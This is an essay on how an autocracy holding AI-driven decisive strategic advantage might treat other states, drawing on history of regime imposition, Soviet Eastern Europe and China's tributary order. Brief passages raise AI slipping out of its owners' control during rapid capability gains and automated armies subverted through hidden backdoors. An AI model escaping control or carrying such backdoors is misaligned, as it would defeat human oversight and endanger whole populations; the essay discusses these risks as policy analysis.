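# What an autocracy would do with AI dominance over other states

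## The question and what it assumes

Advanced AI may one day give one state so large a lead that no other state could resist it. Writers on AI policy have argued at length about who might gain such a lead and how others could prevent it. They have written less about what the winner would do afterwards, especially what an autocracy would do to countries it no longer had reason to fear. It might annex them, replace their governments with copies of its own, settle for deference, or leave them alone. The answer matters for policy today because much of the case for racing to build advanced AI rests on a belief about how a rival would behave if it won.

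### Hegemon, autocracy, decisive strategic advantage

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the terms on which other states live, whether or not it rules them. Scholars of international relations often distinguish an empire, which governs its subjects' internal affairs, from a hegemon, which controls only their external affairs. The broader definition above leaves open whether a hegemon would also govern internal affairs, because that is the question here. The political scientist John Mearsheimer holds that no state can dominate the whole world, and that a great power can at most dominate its own region. Advanced AI is a reason to reconsider that claim. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a decisive lead could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", where anarchy means the absence of any authority above states.

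An autocracy is a state in which free elections cannot remove the rulers and independent courts cannot check them. The People's Republic of China, ruled by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and a personal dictatorship with no ideology are both autocracies. The definition does not imply a particular foreign policy, since an autocrat may try to conquer other states or avoid dealing with them.

The third term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The advantage is relative to what rivals have, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be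 enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. Under the definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the holder can get its way "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. These definitions all describe what a state could do, so a state might hold such an advantage for a century and use little of it.

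### How AI might produce such a lead

The best-known account is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would supply the equivalent of billions of tireless scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The leading country could then cripple much of an enemy's forces with superhuman hacking, fight with swarms of autonomous drones, and build weapons by the million in robot factories, while its economy grew by tens of percent a year.

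Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a historical example. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years over an Iraqi army of roughly equal size, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a lead that cannot overcome nuclear powers is not decisive in Bostrom's sense. Aschenbrenner therefore adds that better sensors could find missile submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and mass-produced interceptors could stop any remaining missiles.

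*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws the same line. It defines "subnuclear dominance" as the ability to subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, and "strategic monopoly" as the ability to overcome deterrence as well. Under subnuclear dominance, a country such as France would still have its nuclear weapons as a last line of defence, while a country such as Brazil, which has none, would be exposed. Under strategic monopoly, both would be at the dominant state's mercy.

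The lead might not last, because followers usually catch up. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief, common among those who want their own side to dominate, that beyond a certain point the leader can keep or even widen its lead indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one way this could happen. Very fast growth magnifies small differences in growth rates, and a country briefly ahead could secure rare earths, chip materials and sites for power generation before others saw their value.

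### Five outcomes, from most to least intrusive

A hegemon dealing with a weaker state is like a large restaurant chain opening on a street where an independent restaurant has traded for years.

1. Annexation: the hegemon absorbs the other state's territory and governs it directly. The chain buys the restaurant and makes it a branch.
2. Regime imposition: the hegemon uses force, or the threat of force, to install or keep a type of government in another state. The restaurant keeps its own name, but the chain appoints the manager and writes the house rules.
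3. Tributary order: lesser rulers acknowledge the hegemon as their superior and otherwise govern themselves. The owner attends the chain's annual dinner, toasts its founder, and goes home to cook as before.
4. Sphere of influence: the hegemon limits the foreign alignment of states in a region and shuts rival powers out. The owner may cook anything, provided that no competing chain supplies the kitchen.
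5. Non-interference: the hegemon does not meddle in how other states govern themselves. The chain buys and sells on the same street and takes no interest in how the owner runs the place.

The middle of this ranking is approximate. A mild tributary order may intrude less than a strict sphere of influence, because ceremonial duties can constrain a ruler less than a ban on alliances. A hegemon could also treat different states differently, for example by annexing a neighbour it has long claimed, policing the alliances of nearby states and ignoring everyone else.

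The scale also measures only intrusion into government, not harm. A hegemon could strip a country's mines without touching its constitution, and it would not need to govern a population it was willing to kill. Even non-interference would differ from the independence states have now, because it would last only as long as the hegemon chose.

### What advocates of the race take for granted

People who urge the United States to win an AI race seldom work through these possibilities. Their public statements usually assume that an authoritarian lead would produce an authoritarian world. Aschenbrenner writes that "authoritarians could use superintelligence for world conquest". In a *Washington Post* op-ed of July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described one future in which America and its allies spread AI's benefits and another in which authoritarians use AI "to cement and expand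 their power". He added, "There is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called a Chinese win the greatest single risk of AI and borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War formula, "We win, they lose."

The mechanisms these writers describe are milder than their conclusions. Andreessen's essay describes China spreading its methods of population control through 5G networks, Belt and Road infrastructure loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. In a podcast a month later, he predicted that the CCP would "hand a lot of other authoritarian rulers the technology" for a permanent AI-enforced state (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor*). In this account, China helps autocrats already in power, and no government falls. Altman's op-ed,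 in the passages that Axios (2024) quotes, describes authoritarian regimes forcing foreign companies to share user data and building cyberweapons for use against other countries. This is coercion, but a hegemon content with a sphere of influence might do all of it. Neither account includes the further step needed to reach a world without free countries, in which the hegemon overthrows or remakes governments that would otherwise have stayed democratic.

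Aschenbrenner comes closest to facing the difficulty. He says he does not know the CCP's intentions and allows that, even with superintelligence, it might behave responsibly, "leaving each to their own". But he sets that possibility aside because the history of such dictators "is not pretty". Most of the record he cites concerns people the party already rules: the victims of Mao, the Uyghurs in camps, Hong Kong, and those under mass surveillance. This is strong evidence of what the CCP will do to keep power at home. Only two items concern its ambitions abroad: the threat to take Taiwan by force and the aim of a China-centred world order. A tributary order would satisfy that aim.

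Mateusz splits the case for racing into four claims. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, the second that it would be good for the United States to get it, the third that the United States could get it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and the fourth that trying is still the best option even given how rivals would react. Advocates tend to defend the fourth claim and assume the others. But the second depends partly on what another hegemon would do. Mateusz also notes that as of early 2025 the CCP had stated no clear view on whether to pursue AI of this kind, and that wanting to lead in AI is not the same as seeking world domination.

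American plans are no clearer. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges the proponents to say whether they would use a year or two of supremacy to hack the rival's programme, bomb it, share the technology, or simply enjoy the growth until the rival caught up. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* judges that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning looks like. If advocates cannot describe how their own side would use a decisive lead, their confidence about how Beijing would use one deserves some suspicion. Foreign governments may fear that the United States would use such a lead to end their existence as states, a fear that *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling".

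Since those statements, the debate has shifted to who should have access to powerful models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had earlier linked AI to the future of repression, called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that wide access would protect against a future run by a few companies and governments, and Altman was trying to take both sides.

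### Three conditions

The whole inquiry depends on three things being true at once, and each is open to doubt.

Dominance requires a decisive lead in AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two requirements for such a lead. Military capability must jump very quickly, since rivals can keep up with gradual gains, and the new weapons must defeat nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this less likely than racers suppose. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems but fail against one only slightly behind, and earlier general-purpose technologies give little reason to expect that AI would quickly bring military dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that came near a strategic monopoly, with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if necessary.

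Mateusz also questions whether overwhelming power is enough to impose values. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. The few inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, with stone-age tools, have resisted most attempts at contact, often violently, but this is a weak example because nobody has had much reason to subdue them. Mateusz is also asking what America could do within acceptable moral limits, which a ruthless autocrat might not observe. Still, the wars show that a state with a large enough lead to defeat a government may be unable to build a lasting one in its place.

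The AI must also obey its owners. If it does not, the ruler's preferences about foreign governments hardly matter. Katzke and Futerman observe that this condition conflicts with the need for a decisive lead, because such a lead requires capabilities to rise extremely fast, which is when the risk of losing control is, in theory, highest. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to create international means of slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control.

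Finally, the question assumes that the owner of the AI stays autocratic, and AI probably helps with that. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders. Aschenbrenner expects obedient machines to remove that danger, and with it the risk of coups and popular revolts. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever subverts an automated army, through a hidden backdoor or an insider's instructions, may also take over the state. The country would still be an autocracy, but nobody would have studied the new ruler's aims abroad.

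### Why China, and which other cases

At the end of 2026, American companies have the strongest models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, a Chinese state newspaper put it at about 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying American models took effect. Neither country is close to a decisive advantage over the other, so the question is what would follow if an autocracy gained one.

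China is the main case because no other autocracy is as close to AI dominance. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the American lead "narrow and fragile". China's position also doesn't depend on one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. China can also add electricity capacity quickly, which matters because the largest AI systems need enormous amounts of power. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that China had added about as much capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Finally, China offers plenty of evidence, including a long imperial history of ranked relations with its neighbours and an official doctrine of non-interference.

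Conclusions about China need not hold for every autocracy. Russia, for example, has different neighbours, grievances and habits of rule, so it might use AI dominance differently. It is far from the AI frontier, but its president, Vladimir Putin, has said that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", a line Altman quoted in his op-ed.

The remaining case is a democracy that a small group captures through its control of AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to give a state dominance abroad would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than checks and balances could contain, and that the speed and secrecy of a race would make this worse. At the extreme, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes almost all power in the world passing to one country, company or person. Because the United States is ahead, a capture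 there may produce an autocratic hegemon sooner than a Chinese victory would. This case is also the hardest to predict, because the new rulers would have no record of governing as autocrats.

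## Imposing a political system on other states

Strong states have imposed forms of government on weaker ones for at least five hundred years. Catholic kings, revolutionary republics, communist parties and liberal democracies have all done it. None of them had a lead that nobody could resist, but their record is the best available guide to whether an autocracy with such a lead would impose its own system on others.

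### What counts as imposition

Regime imposition includes using force to keep another state's type of government in place, as well as to install a new one. A type of government is a set of rules about who may hold power, such as a one-party state, a hereditary monarchy or an elected parliament. The Soviet Union kept one in place in East Germany in June 1953, when its tanks crushed a workers' uprising and left the same rulers in office.

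Annexation goes further than imposing a political system, because the annexed state ceases to exist. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and ran them as Soviet republics. After the Second World War, Poland kept its flag, its army and a seat at the United Nations, but it is a case of regime imposition because its communist government owed its position to Moscow.

Backing a friendly ruler is narrower than imposing a political system, since a great power can replace one general with another without changing the rules. The two are hard to separate in a personal dictatorship, where the ruler is most of the regime, and researchers distinguish them differently. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, in an article that H-Diplo/ISSF reviewed, use a definition based on "the forcible or coerced removal of the effective leader" of a state. This includes replacing one dictator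 with another, which need not change the type of government. It excludes East Germany in 1953, because the leader stayed.

Voluntary imitation involves no force. More than a dozen new European states adopted democratic institutions after the First World War, largely because the democracies had won it. Inducement lies between force and imitation, as when the United States offered Western Europe reconstruction money under the Marshall Plan and strengthened democratic governments there against communism. A hegemon's political system might therefore spread widely without the hegemon imposing it on anyone.

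### Five centuries of forcible promotion

The political scientist John Owen made the standard count of "forcible regime promotion", which he describes as one state's use of force to alter or preserve another's domestic regime. *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (Owen 2002) identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000, and his later book, *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (Owen 2011), examines more than 200 over 500 years. The count includes failed attempts, such as North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. A list of the cases by intervening state also includes the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia five times, once for each invader. The totals therefore measure how often states tried this, and are a weaker measure of how many countries they transformed.

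The cases cluster in three periods. From the 1520s to the 1680s, rulers in Central and Western Europe fought to make their neighbours Catholic, Lutheran or Calvinist. From the 1760s to the 1850s, the contest in Europe and the Americas was between republics, absolute monarchies and constitutional monarchies. From the 1910s to the 1980s, it was between communism, fascism and liberal democracy, and it reached most of the world. Wars continued between these periods, but few were about how the loser should govern itself.

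A low count for the interval between the 1850s and the 1910s is compatible with strong states taking territory outright. Those decades were the height of European colonial conquest, and the count leaves out colonies because they are not separate states with their own regimes.

Within the clusters, states usually promoted their own institutions, and those that did it once tended to do it again. They chose targets that were strategically important and already unstable. More than one type of regime did this.

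Owen's explanation combines ideology with insecurity. Believers in one type of regime form networks that cross borders, as the Jesuits, the early Freemasons and the Socialist International did, so a revolt or war in one country polarises people in many others. A government then has sympathisers abroad, while its rivals have sympathisers inside its borders. If it also needs more power against other states, it can bring a smaller country over to its side with little effort by putting its sympathisers in office there and giving them institutions that will keep them in power. In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen adds that suppressing a rival ideology next door can also make a government safer from its own opponents.

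Contests between political systems fade when one state visibly outperforms those with rival systems. Communism lost its appeal as a transnational movement when the Soviet Union fell behind the United States in the 1970s and 1980s.

Owen's theory is mixed on whether a state with overwhelming AI would impose its system on others. Such a state would have little to fear from foreign armies, which removes half of Owen's explanation. Its lead would also make its system look successful, and earlier contests between systems ended when one looked more successful than its rivals. But its rulers might still fear their own subjects, and a free country next door could still inspire those subjects to seek freedom themselves.

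### What spreads under an autocratic hegemon

In *Aftershocks* (2017), Seva Gunitsky argues that types of government spread in waves after "hegemonic shocks", meaning sudden rises and declines of great powers. Gunitsky supports this with case studies from the twentieth century and uses an index of national capabilities to date each shift in power. American success in the First World War produced a wave of democracies. Germany's recovery from the Depression, while the democracies stagnated, made fascism attractive. After 1945 democracy and communism both expanded, each backed by a victorious army, and the Soviet collapse later brought down most communist regimes. Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) discuss the book with Gunitsky in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*.

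The shock leads to the wave through coercion, inducement and emulation. Coercion matters most after a great war, because war temporarily makes occupation easier and more legitimate. The fascist wave spread first through emulation and German economic influence, and only later through violent conquest.

An autocracy that leapt ahead through AI would cause one of the largest shocks imaginable, so Gunitsky's argument implies that many governments would become more authoritarian, some of them by choice. In the reply to reviewers, Gunitsky similarly says that a sudden rise by China, perhaps helped by an economic crisis that discredited democracy, could lead more countries to abandon democratic institutions. Gunitsky calls China a "largely non-proselytizing rising power" so far, but the history of other rising powers suggests that this will not last.

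Kyle Lascurettes, one of the book's reviewers, objects that two of the three mechanisms assume that hegemons want to spread their own system, yet Gunitsky offers no theory of why they would. Gunitsky concedes that the book concentrates on consequences and leaves causes aside.

In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), Carles Boix proposes and tests a motive for imposing a political system on other states. He gives two reasons for an authoritarian great power to prefer authoritarian clients. First, a dictator who depends on a patron is a safer ally than an elected government, which may lose office to a party that wants to leave the alliance. Second, a small democracy can serve as a base for spreading democratic ideas and helping a democratic movement inside the great power. Boix notes that the first reason weakens when the hegemon has no democratic rival, because a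 disloyal client would have no other patron to turn to. The second reason would therefore matter most for an autocracy with a decisive lead.

Boix's historical example is the Holy Alliance of Russia, Austria and Prussia, which dominated continental Europe after Napoleon's defeat. In the Troppau protocol of 1820, its members promised to use arms if necessary "to bring back the guilty state into the bosom of the Great Alliance". They put down liberal revolts in Naples and Piedmont in 1821 and in Spain in 1822–23, and did the same in Italy, Poland, Cracow and Hungary over the next three decades. The only exception was Belgium, which Britain protected.

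The statistical test uses data on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000, taken every ten years. It scores democracy from 0 to 1 and asks how strongly a country's income predicts its later score under different international orders. In simplified form the model is:

democracy now = a × democracy ten years ago + (b + c) × log of income per head ten years ago + country effect + year effect

Here b is the effect of income when all the great powers are democracies, and c is the adjustment for any other kind of order. The last column below converts each result into the predicted change in a country's democracy score ten years after its income doubles.

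| International order | Years | Effect of log income (b + c) | Change if income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All great powers democratic | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | 0.172 | +0.12 |
| Alliances that mix regime types | 1849–1917 | 0.081 | +0.06 |
| Democratic and autocratic blocs | 1933–1990 | 0.104 | +0.07 |
| Authoritarian hegemony | 1800–1848 | −0.027 | −0.02 |

Getting richer normally makes a country more likely to become democratic, but this link disappears under authoritarian hegemony. Boix also estimates that Soviet control on its own lowered a country's democracy score by almost 0.2, nearly a fifth of the scale.

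The bottom row is much weaker evidence than the others. It describes a single episode, at a time when democracy was rare everywhere for reasons that had little to do with Russia or Austria. Boix's figures show almost no correlation between income and democracy in 1850. When Boix estimates the years 1800–1849 separately, with only 74 observations, the income effect is 0.339 with a standard error of 0.346, so the true effect could easily be zero. The Soviet estimate is more reliable because it compares countries at a time when democracy was common elsewhere.

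### Eastern Europe, 1944 to 1948

The Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe is the clearest modern case of an autocracy remaking its neighbours. In April 1945 Stalin told Milovan Djilas, a visiting Yugoslav communist, that in this war, unlike earlier ones, "whoever occupies a territory also imposes on it his own social system". Djilas published the remark in 1962, long after breaking with communism, so the wording rests on his memory, but the remark fits Soviet conduct in most of the region.

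The Soviet Union occupied countries in Eastern Europe before imposing its political system on them. Its forces entered Poland, Romania and Bulgaria in 1944 and had taken Hungary and most of Czechoslovakia by May 1945. In July 1944 Moscow set up a committee of Polish communists and their allies in Lublin to rival the Polish government in exile in London. In March 1945 Soviet police invited sixteen leaders of the Polish underground to talks, arrested them and took them to Moscow for trial.

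Stalin had promised free elections at Yalta in February 1945, and at first a coalition of several parties governed each country. Communists usually took the interior ministry, which controlled the police. Where a government resisted, Moscow intervened directly. In Romania, the Soviet envoy Andrei Vyshinsky arrived in February 1945 and within days forced King Michael to appoint a communist-dominated cabinet.

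Elections then became a formality. Hungary held a free vote in November 1945, and the Smallholders' Party won 57 percent against 17 percent for the communists. The Soviet commander still insisted on a coalition, and the communists got control of the police. Over the next two years they split and intimidated the majority party piece by piece, a method that their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, later compared to slicing salami. Soviet forces arrested the Smallholders' general secretary in February 1947, and the prime minister resigned under threat that May. In Romania and Poland, communists rigged the elections of November 1946 and January 1947.

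Czechoslovakia was the last country to come under communist rule. Its case is the most puzzling because Soviet troops had left at the end of 1945 and the communists had won 38 percent of the vote in a fairly free election in 1946. In July 1947 Stalin made the Czechoslovak government withdraw from talks on the Marshall Plan. In February 1948 most of the non-communist ministers resigned in protest at communist control of the police, expecting to bring the government down. The communists filled the streets with armed workers, and President Edvard Beneš gave way. By the end of that year every country in the region was in effect a one-party state.

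This history fits Owen's theory, because the Soviet leadership was insecure and had ideological allies ready to govern. It is less clear that Stalin had a fixed plan from the start, since Soviet pressure grew much heavier after the United States announced the Marshall Plan in June 1947, which Moscow took as an attempt to buy the region back. Stalin's maxim also fits Austria poorly. The Red Army occupied the east of the country for ten years, then left in 1955 in return for neutrality, without installing communism. Finland kept its democracy on similar terms.

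### The Brezhnev Doctrine

Twenty years later, a regime the Soviet Union had imposed began to change from within. In 1968 Alexander Dubček, the new leader of the Czechoslovak communists, abolished censorship and promised "socialism with a human face". He repeatedly assured Moscow that Czechoslovakia would stay in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, but the Soviet Union and its allies invaded in August. In Warsaw that November, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev justified the invasion by arguing that when hostile forces tried to turn a socialist country back towards capitalism, it became the concern of all socialist countries. Western commentators called this the Brezhnev Doctrine.

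In 1956, the Hungarian government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact before Soviet tanks crushed the revolution, so Moscow could claim to be defending its alliance. The Czechoslovak government made no such move in 1968, and a hegemon that cared only about foreign alignment could have left Dubček in place. But Soviet leaders feared that free newspapers in Czechoslovakia would unsettle East Germany, Poland and Soviet Ukraine, which is almost exactly Boix's second motive.

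The regimes remained dependent on that guarantee. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, argues that the revolutions of 1989 became possible because Mikhail Gorbachev had abandoned the doctrine. Dissidents had demanded reform for decades but could achieve little while the Red Army was ready to shoot. Once it no longer was, communist governments across the region fell within months. Lascurettes points out that most of the measured decline in Soviet power came afterwards, between 1990 and 1992. On that reading, Moscow became much weaker because it stopped holding its satellites, and weakness was not the reason it lost them.

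### The record of failure

Most attempts to remake another country's government have gone worse than the Soviet one. Downes's 2021 book *Catastrophic Success* covers about 120 regime changes imposed between 1816 and 2008. It divides them into those that only remove a leader, those that also build new institutions, and those that restore an earlier regime, according to a note from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo. These interventions raised the risk of civil war and of the new leader's violent removal. They also did not make conflict between the intervener and its target less likely, according to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which Downes co-directs. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that replacing only the leader was the most common type and the most likely to go wrong.

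Downes identifies two ways this happens. The old army may disintegrate, and its soldiers may take their weapons into an insurgency. Or the new leader may have to answer to both a foreign patron and the population at home, who want different things. The leader then risks a revolt by obeying the patron or a quarrel with the patron by listening to the population.

Shared institutions do not remove the second problem. Yugoslavia had a communist government from 1945, which Moscow had helped into power, but by 1948 its leader, Tito, and Stalin were open enemies. Yugoslavia is a slightly imperfect example of an imposed government, since Tito's partisans had done most of the fighting themselves and owed the Red Army less than other communist parties did. But it also shows that an imposed ruler with more support at home needs the patron less.

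The statistics may exaggerate the damage. Owen found that interveners pick countries that are already unstable, and some of those would have had civil wars anyway. Downes and Monten tried to correct for this in their article and still found that removing a leader by force rarely produced a democracy. PRIO's reviewer thought Downes could have chosen the cases in his book more carefully.

The United States also complicates the picture because, although a democracy, it often installed or protected autocrats during the Cold War. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* catalogues American attempts to overthrow governments in that period, most of them secret. Covert methods included assassination, sponsoring coups and arming dissidents. University of Notre Dame's *virtual spheres of influence and great power politics* (2020) reports at least 64 covert attempts. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-3*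 (2021) notes that American leaders chose covert action more often than open intervention, despite their professed liberal principles. Counts of open force therefore miss a large part of what great powers do.

Owen's cases show the same pattern. Including the coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973, which Owen left out, the United States used force to promote or protect a regime ten times between 1950 and 1973, and none of those regimes had a system like its own. The Soviet Union promoted its own system in 13 of 14 cases between 1944 and 1979, all but Austria. Boix argues that a democratic power facing a rival will accept a dictator in a poor country if the likely alternative is a revolution that sides with the enemy. An autocratic power has no such conflict between its principles and its interests. Being a democracy is a weak predictor of what system a hegemon will install abroad, and being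 a communist autocracy has been a much better one.

### Would these costs deter a hegemon that nobody could resist?

Some would, but fewer than the record suggests at first sight.

Several of the difficulties of imposing a political system on another state came from rival powers. The United States armed insurgents in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union and China armed those in South Vietnam. A state with a decisive lead in AI could cut off such help. It also wouldn't have to worry that an invasion would drive other countries into an opposing alliance, since no alliance could stop it.

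Local resistance can end foreign rule even when no other great power intervenes. The Ming dynasty gave up governing Vietnam in 1427 after years of revolt. Soldiers, police and informers cost money, and a distant government rarely knows whom to trust. Advanced AI might greatly reduce both problems. If it did, the historical failures would be poor evidence about the future, because they happened when rulers grew tired of the effort or ran out of people willing to do the work.

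Whether an outcome is a failure also depends on what the intervener wanted. Downes counts civil war as a bad result, and for the population it plainly is. But a ruler who only wanted to prevent a successful democracy next door might accept a neighbour in chaos, or even find it useful as a warning to people at home. The findings on civil war should therefore deter a hegemon that wants stable and productive clients, but do little to deter one that doesn't care about having them.

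Disloyal clients would matter less too. The ruler with two masters is in trouble because the patron keeps making demands, over bases, trade or votes in international bodies. A hegemon that could enforce those demands directly would not need a loyal government, which weakens the case for imposing one. Dominance thus makes it easier to impose a political system but also removes some of the reasons to do so. The main remaining reason is fear of foreign examples, along with any sincere belief that the system ought to be universal.

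### When hegemons imposed their system and when they held back

In the reply to Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky suggests that a hegemon's behaviour after a shock depends on how constrained it is and how threatened it feels. After 1918 the United States was constrained in Europe and faced no serious threat, so it did little. After 1945 it was less constrained and more threatened, and it rebuilt whole countries. In the 1990s it had almost no constraints but also faced few threats, so it was less inclined to occupy other countries until the attacks of September 2001 made it feel threatened.

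An autocracy with AI dominance would start from an even stronger version of the position the United States held in the 1990s. That comparison is mildly reassuring, but some imposition still took place in that decade. American forces restored an elected president in Haiti in 1994 and intervened in Bosnia and Kosovo. A dominant state needs only a small motive to intervene when the target is weak and the operation takes little effort.

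Whether great powers impose their political systems on other states has depended as much on ideological division as on threat. Boix observes that between 1849 and 1917, alliances cut across types of regime. Liberal Britain fought Russia alongside Napoleon III's France, and the French Republic later made a defensive pact with the Tsar. A government that overthrew monarchies or republics would have been attacking the legitimacy of its own allies, so great powers made little effort to shape the constitutions of smaller states. A hegemon that needed no allies would not have that reason for restraint.

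Opportunity also explains much of where and when autocracies have imposed their systems. The Soviet Union imposed communism mainly where its army already stood at the end of a war, and the Holy Alliance sent troops after a revolt had already broken out. Neither sought out stable, distant countries to convert. Distance protected many states in the past, but it would protect them less against a power that could reach any capital.

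Imposing a system also required local people willing to run the new regime. Moscow could draw on a communist party in every country it occupied. Some of these parties were tiny, and their leaders had often spent years in the Soviet Union. A personal dictator without a doctrine has no such following abroad. He or she could still bribe or threaten foreign politicians into taking office, but this would be more a matter of backing friendly rulers than of spreading a system, and the dictator would have little reason to care what form of government they led.

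## The tributary order as a model of dominance

The Ming and Qing emperors, who ruled China from 1368 to 1912, had far more people, money and soldiers than the kings of Korea, Vietnam or the Ryukyu Islands. For most of that time, the emperors neither governed these kingdoms nor tried to remake them. They wanted the kings to acknowledge the emperor as their superior, and the kings did. If a modern hegemon behaved the same way, other countries would lose rank and some freedom in foreign affairs but keep their own governments. Historians disagree about how far the old order worked this way. They also disagree about why the emperors held back, which matters more here because some of the possible reasons would not apply to a state with an overwhelming lead in AI.

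### Missions, seals and calendars

A king joined the order by sending envoys to the Chinese capital with local products as gifts. The envoys performed the kotow before the emperor. In full, this meant kneeling three times and touching the head to the ground nine times. The emperor gave the king a seal and recognised him as the lawful ruler of his country, an act called investiture. In theory the world had only one emperor, and other rulers were kings. A tributary also dated its official letters by the Chinese calendar, which numbered years by the emperor's reign.

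Fairbank and Têng (1941), in *On The Ch'ing Tributary System*, compare investiture to a medieval European lord's grant to a vassal. They also note that the kotow was a normal part of Chinese court life. China's own ministers performed it to the emperor, and the emperor performed it to Heaven, so the ceremony gave all mankind a place in one order.

China decided how often each country could send a mission, and higher-ranked countries could send more missions and had better trading rights. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) counts 74 Vietnamese missions under the Ming, or one every 3.7 years, and another 42 between 1644 and 1839. Korea, which was much closer, sent more than 600 between 1368 and 1567. A Vietnamese embassy could include hundreds of people and typically stayed in Beijing for six months, so the two governments also used these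 visits to exchange news and settle business.

Tribute also gave foreigners a way to trade with China. Merchants travelled with the envoys, and some pretended to be envoys. Benedict de Goez, a Jesuit who crossed Central Asia in 1604, described traders forging letters from kings to get into China. The emperor usually gave back more than he received. Fairbank and Têng suggest that the court cared mainly about the moral meaning of tribute and the foreigners about the profits, though they think it too simple to say that China bought its neighbours' submission. They quote the historian T. F. Tsiang, who held that the court wanted security and that its doctrine "imposed nothing on foreign peoples who chose to remain outside".

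Korean and Japanese rulers also sought the Chinese emperor's approval, to varying degrees, to strengthen their legitimacy at home, as the political scientist Ji-Young Lee shows. A Chinese seal made a usurper's claim to the throne harder to dismiss.

### Joseon Korea

The Joseon dynasty ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, and historians often call it the model tributary. In ordinary years the Chinese emperor controlled very little there and kept no resident official in Seoul. The king chose his ministers, raised his taxes and commanded his army, and the emperor's investiture usually confirmed a succession that had already happened. The founder of the dynasty, Yi Seong-gye, took the throne in a coup and reigned for six years without receiving investiture. In 1871 the Qing foreign office told a foreign government that Korea was a tributary but that China "has never interfered" with its politics,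 religion or laws.

Larsen, in *Comforting Fictions* (2016), argues that this picture suited both sides because it presented an unequal and coercive relationship as Confucian benevolence. The early Ming emperors demanded so much gold and silver that Koreans melted down Buddhist images to pay. They took Korean boys to serve as palace eunuchs and girls for the imperial harem. When a Korean letter gave offence, they had the men who wrote it sent to China, where some died in prison and others had their faces tattooed as criminals before going home. Larsen dates the end of these demands to 1479. Relations were then close to the ideal for about a century, until Japan invaded Korea in 1592. The Ming sent armies to help, but their commanders mostly ignored the king, and their negotiators bypassed him in talks with the Japanese.

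The Manchus, who later ruled China as the Qing, invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636. They made King Injo prostrate himself before their ruler and carried off two princes and thousands of other captives. By the end of the century, the relationship had settled into a routine of tribute missions, investiture of Korean kings and use of the Qing calendar, which lasted until the 1870s. Larsen finds it odd that Korea behaved most like a model tributary towards the dynasty it most despised. Korean scholars thought the Manchus barbarians, and in private papers they kept dating events by the calendar of the fallen Ming. The Qing received the correct forms in official letters and didn't police the rest. An essay in The Strategist similarly describes Ming China's neighbours as deferring to its ranking of states without necessarily accepting it as legitimate.

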